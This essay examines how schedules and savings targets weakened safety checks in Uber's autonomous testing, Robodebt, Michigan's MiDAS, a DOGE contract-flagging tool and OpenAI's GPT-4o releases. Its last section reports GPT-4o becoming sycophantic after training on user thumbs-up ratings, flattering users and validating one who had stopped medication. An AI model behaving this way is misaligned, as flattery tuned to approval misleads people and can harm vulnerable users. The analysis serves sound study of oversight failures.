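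Uber's records show 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the fatal crash. Other vehicles hit Uber's cars in 33 of them, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. Pedestrians vandalised stationary Uber cars in two more. An Uber car hit something in only two cases. In one, it struck a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and in the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

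None of these resembled Herzberg's death, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Like NASA's 24 safe Shuttle flights before *Challenger*, this record was reassuring but weak evidence of the risk of a rare event. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because "everything was going so well". He called the crash predictable in everything except its time and place. That is easier to say afterwards, but pedestrians crossing mid-block are an ordinary hazard in a city, and Uber's training covered them.

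### The evidence of pressure

None of the NTSB's 19 findings identifies schedule or cost pressure as a cause. The closest evidence of such pressure in its report is Uber's explanation that using one operator per car let it run more cars. The rest of the evidence comes from journalists, who relied on internal documents and on employees, most of them anonymous.

*Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), a New York Times article from the week after the crash, reported that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the operator. The article drew on 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the Arizona tests. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California in 2017. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted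 interventions differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 to one.

The 13-mile figure complicates the idea that Vasquez had relaxed because the system worked so well. A lap of her route was 11.2 miles, so an operator would have had to intervene almost once a lap on average, though perhaps most interventions were routine and felt harmless. The target also created a risk, because engineers can reduce interventions by making a system less ready to hand over control. The NTSB reported the same criticism of California's rule requiring companies to publish how often their systems disengage.

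Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, planned to take a test ride in April 2018, according to *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, Matousek's summary of the New York Times article. Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car* noted that he had considered closing the self-driving unit, which needed billions of dollars. The Arizona team wanted to give him a ride without human intervention, according to a Times passage quoted by Boing Boing (2018). The staff presumably thought a good demonstration would help secure the unit's future.

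Uber was also collecting miles faster. Its total rose from one million in September 2017, just as it moved to one operator per car, to more than three million at the time of the crash. Some employees told managers that people working alone might find it harder to stay alert. Uber replied to Matousek that it had made the change slowly, and that the second person's job had been to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe.

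Business Insider investigated Uber's self-driving unit later in 2018. Its sources included half a dozen people who had worked at Uber when Herzberg died, and it checked their accounts against emails and other documents. Removing the second operator meant two drivers could log twice as many miles, according to its article *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. One engineer compared the remaining operator's extra work to looking at a phone for 10 to 15% of the time. Business Insider also reported that Eric Meyhofer, who led the unit, wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures such as miles driven.

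The same investigation linked the braking design to a year-end demonstration. Managers pressed engineers to make the ride smoother before the event, according to the summary in Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*. One document asked them to aim for no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, an email announced that Uber was turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own, according to Ars Technica's *Uber self-driving team was preparing for CEO demo before fatal crash*. Uber's managers insisted this was for safety.

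Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi told staff the investigation did not truly reflect what had happened in the unit, but also said "we have screwed up". Meyhofer accused the journalists of sensationalism and cited survey scores to defend the unit's culture, but a source told Business Insider that the scores were wrong.

The evidence that pressure played a part is strongest for the removal of the second operator. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars, and the journalists' sources inside the company said the same. The official and unofficial explanations for the limits on braking are hard to separate, because a false alarm is both dangerous and unpleasant for a passenger. Other drivers had run into the back of Uber's cars 25 times, so the company had some reason to worry about sudden stops, although the NTSB did not establish what caused those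 crashes. The press account also overstates the limits on braking, because the software could still brake at up to 0.71 g after the delay if that would avoid a collision.

No report connects the decision to switch off Volvo's braking with a deadline, but Uber's later changes suggest that time was part of the obstacle. Within nine months, its engineers had moved the radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority. The technical conflict was real, but Uber could have resolved it before testing on public roads if it had been willing to wait.

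### The email of 13 March

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group, sent an 890-word warning to Meyhofer, to the unit's head of software, and to five other executives and lawyers. The Information published it that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (Efrati, 2018). Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. He also complained that some operators lacked proper training and that Uber kept people who repeatedly made mistakes.

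According to Fortune (2018), a car was damaged "nearly every other day" in February, and Miller thought the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". He also described near misses, as Alphr's *Uber aware cars were “routinely in accidents” just days before fatal accident* reported. Another driver had to take evasive action to avoid one of Uber's cars, and a different car drove along a pavement for several metres. Miller claimed that nobody reviewed such events until days or weeks later.

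His figures look very different from the 37 events in the NTSB's report, or about two a month, and neither source explains the difference. The NTSB counted only events in autonomous mode, while Miller also blamed operators, so he may have included damage from ordinary driving. Uber may also have left minor scrapes out of its formal records.

Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He had resigned or was about to leave when he wrote, and he left without a direct answer, although road.cc reported that someone told him Uber would look into the matter. Uber later included some of his points in its safety review. Five days was very little time to retrain operators or hire more, but it was long enough to stop testing. The email shows that senior managers had a written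 warning about the operators, with a remedy that Uber adopted after Herzberg's death, though it does not show that Miller foresaw this particular crash.

### Who faced the consequences

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

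The NTSB had found fault with the company's safety culture but had no power to punish anyone, so the difference between the two outcomes does not contradict its findings. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, the self-driving car commentator Brad Templeton accepted that a bad safety driver was the main problem, but held managers responsible for putting such a person in the car alone.

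### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. It resumed on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. According to the NTSB, it had made these changes by then:

- Two operators rode in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
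- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while the car drove itself.
- Uber's software braked without the one-second delay, and did so even if it could only soften a crash.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.
- A new safety department, independent of the development and testing teams, took over operator training.
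- Any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was testing at up to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how the car would have behaved at 45 mph. The right to ask for a halt is weaker than stop authority, which lets a named person or team order one.

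### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations, only one of them to Uber. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. Submitting one was voluntary, and only 16 companies had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require testing applications that include a plan for managing inattentive operators, and to appoint experts to review them before granting permits. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

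Pennsylvania had already issued guidance in July 2018 that called for a second operator or enhanced driver training at speeds above 25 mph. Officials said the crash had significantly influenced this guidance. Arizona had not changed its requirements by November 2019, so another company could still have tested there as Uber had. In letters that December, the NTSB (2019) asked for responses within 90 days, but it cannot compel a regulator to follow its recommendations.

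In 2021, NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Regulators can learn from those reports, but only after a crash, whereas the NTSB had asked for a review of each company's safeguards. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme for reviewing automated vehicles.

The sixth recommendation asked Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety risks. The company expected this to take until 2024. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, in January 2021.

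## How do savings targets remove human checks from automated decisions?

Uber never published how much it hoped to save by removing the second operator. The Australian government included the expected savings from its Robodebt scheme in the national budget more than a year before the online system opened.

Robodebt was the popular name for a programme that looked for welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported to it with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office, and demanded money back when the two didn't match. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, examined how this came about and made 57 recommendations. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

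### The saving that depended on removing staff

In May 2015 the government adopted welfare measures that it expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly through income matching. The department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

Until then, the department's officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. At that rate the new reviews would have taken 43 years. The department could reach its savings target only by removing officers from most cases, and the commission called online processing "critical to achieving the predicted savings". The designers left the compliance division's telephone number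 off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online.

The estimate was also poor. It put gross savings from the 866,857 reviews at $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per review. But officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years and had probably found most of the money. Many of the remaining discrepancies did not indicate an overpayment.

### How averaging creates a false debt

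Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office's data gave a total for a longer period, which could be the whole financial year. If a recipient did not respond, or agreed that the total was right, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 from July to December and then loses her job. From January to June she has no income, reports this every fortnight, and correctly receives benefits. Her employer reports the $26,000 without saying which months she worked. Averaging assigns her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

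The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Under simplified, invented rules, she receives $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | $75 |
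| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to $5,525, although she owes nothing. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to $6,077.50.

The error is easy to miss because the annual total is correct. If the website asks her to confirm that she earned $26,000, she can honestly say yes, and doing so leads to the debt. If her employer had given the dates of her job, the software would have assigned $2,000 to each fortnight she worked and found no overpayment.

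Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Officers sometimes used it before Robodebt, often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real income. But many people on benefits have irregular work, and Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government's own data contradicted the assumption of steady earnings.

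The department's 2015 pilots gave an early sign of how often the software would resort to averaging, because only about 40% of people made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission concluded that 60% of reviews at full scale could be expected to produce debts that were "probably inaccurate". The real figure was worse, as by late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

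Nobody had properly evaluated the pilots before the full launch in September 2016, and the department had put off testing the website's screens with users until 2017. The department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

### The legal advice

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes.

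Eleven days later, a draft of the budget proposal said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it claimed that the department would assess income as before, which the commission found to be false. A law allowing averaging would have had to change people's past entitlements, and Holmes thought it would certainly have met opposition in parliament. The commission also found that Morrison had failed to ensure that the cabinet was properly informed, and it rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

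The government had several later chances to stop the scheme. In 2017 a lawyer at Social Services advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, without citing any statute or case. Officials gave this advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, and at first held back the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman did not question the scheme's legality in the report, so ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz wrote in a draft that the law did not permit averaging, but Social Services never asked for a final version. Appeals tribunal members also overturned individual debts, but Human Services corrected those cases without changing the system.

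In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone that November, shortly before it settled a case in the Federal Court. Most of the harm happened after the problems became public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751, or about four in five, in the later phases.

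The evidence that cost pressure led to the removal of a safeguard is much stronger here than in Uber's case, because the commission itself made the connection. It described a "powerful drive for savings" and found that senior officials measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved. That drive explains why officers were removed from the process. It does less to explain why the Ombudsman was misled, which the commission attributed to dishonesty, or the hostility towards welfare recipients that Holmes saw in the politics of the time.

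### What the government said in its defence

Ministers argued that they had a duty to recover taxpayers' money and that the method had not changed. Officials told the Ombudsman that averaged income was the best evidence available when a recipient had provided nothing better. These arguments had some basis, since the department had matched data with the tax office for years and some people had been overpaid.

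Officers had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, but under Robodebt it became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversal of the burden of proof on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, but Robodebt recipients often did not know that a decision was pending. Letters went to old addresses. People needed pay records from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business.

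### What it cost

Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney. The government refunded or cancelled $1.751 billion, including $746 million returned to about 381,000 people. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

The scheme lost money even before the largest compensation payment. The commission estimated that it cost $971 million and saved $406 million, a net loss of $565 million, according to the Department of Social Services' July 2023 transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Part of the cost came from replacing the human contact that the scheme had removed. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions.

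In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of $112 million in interest, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The lawyers appealed in 2024, after the royal commission had uncovered new evidence. The court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, which would make the average payment $3,800. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government then planned a law to exclude this money from income tests, so that compensation for wrongly calculated benefits would not reduce recipients' current benefits.

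### A simple rule, without machine learning

Robodebt's software applied fixed rules written by programmers and could not depart from them, as the commission explained in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It did not use machine learning, and it was not AI under the definition Carney uses, which covers systems that produce predictions or decisions "without explicit programming".

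Robodebt's lessons still apply to AI because the decisive mistake was acting on the output without checking it. Removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to the commission's report as quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. A department that replaced the averaging rule with a trained model would still have to decide who investigates mismatches and who pays for that work.

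Errors in a trained model would also be harder to explain, because there may be no single rule to recalculate. Simple arithmetic could show what was wrong with averaging, yet the government still took three years after the full launch to stop using it. The commission warned that the speed and scale of AI could make a future failure even more damaging.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan automated fraud accusations three years before Robodebt's full launch. The state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. It cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

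In 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to handle claims and identify fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who helped unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. State officials defended the system, saying it saved money, streamlined the process and rooted out fraud.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The error rate may have been different in the cases the state didn't review. But according to Bridge Michigan, the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, so false accusations were common on either measure.

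A wrong finding could cost someone far more than the benefits in question. According to FOX 17 (2016), innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, but the state's auditor found the following year that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better. People cannot easily contest a finding without knowing its basis. Some people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

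### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had at least 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, gave part of the review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of an AI tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica (2025) reported this in June after obtaining the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged.

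The tool used a language model first to extract basic details, such as the contract's total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. In both steps the model received only the contract's first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words. ProPublica noted in an analysis of the instructions that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for.

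The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The error came from asking a language model for values when accurate ones could have been looked up in public databases.

Judging which contracts mattered was harder. Lavingia instructed the model to spare "direct patient care", but did not explain how the VA worked or which contracts the law required. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was several steps removed from patients. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had failed to extract any details of the maintenance contract, so it treated it as administrative support and recommended cancelling it.

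Lavingia and his colleagues revised the instructions, but ProPublica found that the clarifications prompted by past errors dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one clarification probably followed a complaint from someone at DOGE that the tool was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have made a similar effort to stop it from flagging too many contracts.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said VA staff had corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended without human review. The department called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said its experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling them.

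This is an important difference from Robodebt, where the software's calculation could become a debt without anyone looking at it. It is less clear how thorough the human review was. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justification to 255 characters. The VA said in a press release, quoted by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, that its experts could stop any cancellation that would harm veterans. But the email, the employees' accounts and the press release all date from before Lavingia's tool, so none shows how reviewers treated its list.

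It is also unclear how much harm the tool caused. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, but this does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. According to ProPublica, Democrats on the Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts in all and found significant errors in the VA's own lists.

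### Why a check looks like a loss

Once a government has budgeted for a saving, a check that finds false debts can appear to lose money. Suppose a department raises 100 debts of $1,000 each, and 60 of them are false. Without a check, it records $100,000 in savings, and the false debts stay in that total until someone successfully challenges them. If it pays an officer $50 to check each debt, it spends $5,000 and finds that people owe only $40,000. Compared with the budget, the check appears to lose $65,000, although $60,000 of that was never the department's money.

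Robodebt fits this description closely. In Michigan, the shortage of money, the loss of human adjudicators and the burden on claimants are well documented, but there is no comparable published target. The VA tool fits less well because the department kept a human check, even though the president's order imposed a deadline and DOGE wanted cuts. The department's own employees had to find errors first, and that burden would reach patients only if the employees missed something important.

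In all three cases, the people who would gain from finding an error had the least time or information to find it. Robodebt recipients could not work out how the department had calculated their debts, because the notices did not show the calculation. An officer with access to the file and the power to question employers could have settled many of these cases with a phone call. Automation had moved much of that work to people who could do it only slowly, or not at all, and the budget did not include their unpaid hours.

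The royal commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such savings and give them to the finance department to test. It also wanted any legal advice about the need for legislation to accompany a budget proposal to the cabinet. These changes would have made it harder to approve Robodebt without discussing averaging, but they would not by themselves stop a government from counting a saving before a pilot had shown that it was real. Carney thinks the wider reforms since the commission help people who want to challenge a decision but do little about the structural reasons governments adopt such systems, including the wish to spend less.

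## Why were chatbots released despite doubts about them?

In spring 2024, OpenAI invited employees to a party for its new model, GPT-4o, before its safety team had begun the final tests. OpenAI's leaders had chosen a launch date, and some of the people responsible for the tests thought it left them too little time. The leaders had no savings target to meet, unlike the officials behind Robodebt.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

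OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. In July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed these checks into one week to meet the launch date. One of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

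OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said a week was enough to complete the tests because the team had practised beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

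He still called the timing "squeezed", and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The fallback plan would have dealt with a clearly bad result without moving the date. It was less useful for an ambiguous result, because someone would have needed time to repeat a test or interpret it.

The two sides therefore agree that OpenAI scheduled the tests to fit the launch date, but disagree about whether this made the tests worse. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post did not report any danger that the testers had missed. Outsiders had little information at the time because OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), almost three months after the launch.

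Two former employees described problems beyond the GPT-4o launch. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, so his was not a first-hand account of the GPT-4o tests.

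### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he took his own life on 11 April 2025. The family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch forward after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time.

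The lawyers attribute the single week to "reports" and quote remarks that the Post had published, so their complaint doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's account. The Post had not reported that OpenAI planned months of tests or that Altman overruled anyone. Lawyers in another case repeated both allegations in the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states allege that OpenAI hurried from one release to the next with too little safety testing and used flattery to keep people engaged. The courts had not yet decided these claims in October 2026.

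Even if every allegation about the schedule is true, the link to Adam Raine's death is less direct than it looks, because the tests the Post described were for catastrophic risks. A model could pass all of them and still respond badly to a teenager in distress.

The lawyers' more relevant evidence comes from results that OpenAI published in August 2025 alongside a later model, GPT-5. When testers asked GPT-4o a single question about self-harm instructions, it gave an acceptable answer every time. In conversations with several exchanges, it did so 73.5% of the time. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before launch. If they are right, three months of the same tests would have produced the same perfect score, and more time would have helped only if someone had used it to design a test that resembled a real conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that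 August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

### Days instead of months

By April 2025, OpenAI was giving testers just days to evaluate its newest models, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing in 2023, but some testers now had less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's updated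 Preparedness Framework.

Comparing testing times can mislead, since a company may automate work that once took people weeks. But the people who spoke to the Financial Times also complained of less thorough tests and a lack of resources. Their complaints concerned new models such as o3. Two weeks later OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o. Its tests for that update did not measure the fault, and no published account suggests that it had shortened them.

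### How user ratings encouraged flattery

The update reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025 and made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". When another reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

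OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explained how this had happened. Engineers first train a model on example answers. They then have it answer many prompts, score its answers, and adjust it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

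For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. The company changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data as well. Each change had looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

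An invented example shows how two harmless-looking changes can do this. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Engineers then test two new signals, each of which scores the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Each new signal gets a quarter of the weight, and the primary signal keeps the rest.

| Signals in use | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
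|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary signal and one new signal | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Primary signal and both new signals | 0.60 | 0.70 |

An engineer who tested each new signal alone would see the honest answer score higher. With both added, training would push the model towards flattery, even though nobody had changed the primary signal. OpenAI has not published the real weights of its reward signals, and it identified only the user ratings as new, so the actual interaction was probably less clear-cut.

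### What the checks found

OpenAI tested the update in several ways. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.

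The fourth check, known inside the company as a "vibe check", was a hands-on trial by experienced staff. Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged.

No evaluation in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, discourages it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the process. A suitable test would not have been hard to find, since Anthropic, a rival developer, had built one in 2022.

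The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the resulting article, describes a more specific warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update, known internally as HH, was too inclined to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

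This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged the problem. Both could be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a finding from the hands-on testing. In that case, staff had already voiced the concern, but the process failed to get it to the people who decided on the launch.

### Choosing the numbers

OpenAI launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", rather than withhold it over a few subjective impressions when its test results were good. It later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared that account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests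 over the testers' judgment.

The good A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and training had already rewarded the model for answers that earned them. If people like flattery, it would raise both the training reward and the test ratings, so the ratings could not expose the problem. The expert testers, who were judging the model against a different standard, the Model Spec, were the ones who noticed something.

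A/B tests also measure averages. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people. Flattery could seriously harm all seven without visibly changing the average rating, and some of them might give the flattering replies a thumbs-up.

This is easier to see in hindsight. Testers often find something slightly off, and a company that stopped for every such finding would release very little. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that then caused no trouble. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the warning the company ignored was rare or routine.

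But instead of either launching or withholding the update, OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong and measured it. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who worried about *Challenger*'s seals in the cold, had no quick way to measure his concern in the hours before the launch, whereas OpenAI's staff could have run an existing sycophancy test. The result might have made their unease count in the launch decision. Doing so would have delayed an update that already seemed popular.

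### The rollback and the promises

By Sunday 27 April it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as it should. That night engineers changed its standing instructions to limit the effect, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief and blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. Its longer post-mortem of 2 May included these promises:

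- OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as launch-blocking, even when A/B results looked good.
- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the launch process.
- Some models would go through an extra "alpha" phase, in which volunteers could try them and give feedback.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
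- Staff would improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The first promise directly addresses the decision that went wrong, because it lets OpenAI stop a launch based on judgement, without numbers to support it. Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI kept these promises. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

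OpenAI also favoured what it could measure when it rolled the update back. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers restored a version from late March, known as GG, because the company wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI's post-mortem describes the restored version only as having "more balanced responses".

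### Was there any pressure?

OpenAI did not mention a deadline, a rival or a growth target in its post-mortem. It also did not identify who approved the launch or what results an update needed to pass, two of the gaps that Georgetown Law listed. It included "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests measure, but did not say how much those patterns mattered.

Employees told the New York Times that by April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT every day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Four employees said that a version called HH had stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is often true, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

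This differs from the pressure on GPT-4o's testers a year earlier. Nobody has reported a deadline for the April update, and wanting people to use the chatbot more often doesn't by itself require an early launch. But it is a reason to prefer one version over another, and it makes a delay less appealing, because the A/B tests had already shown how many return visits the company would give up.

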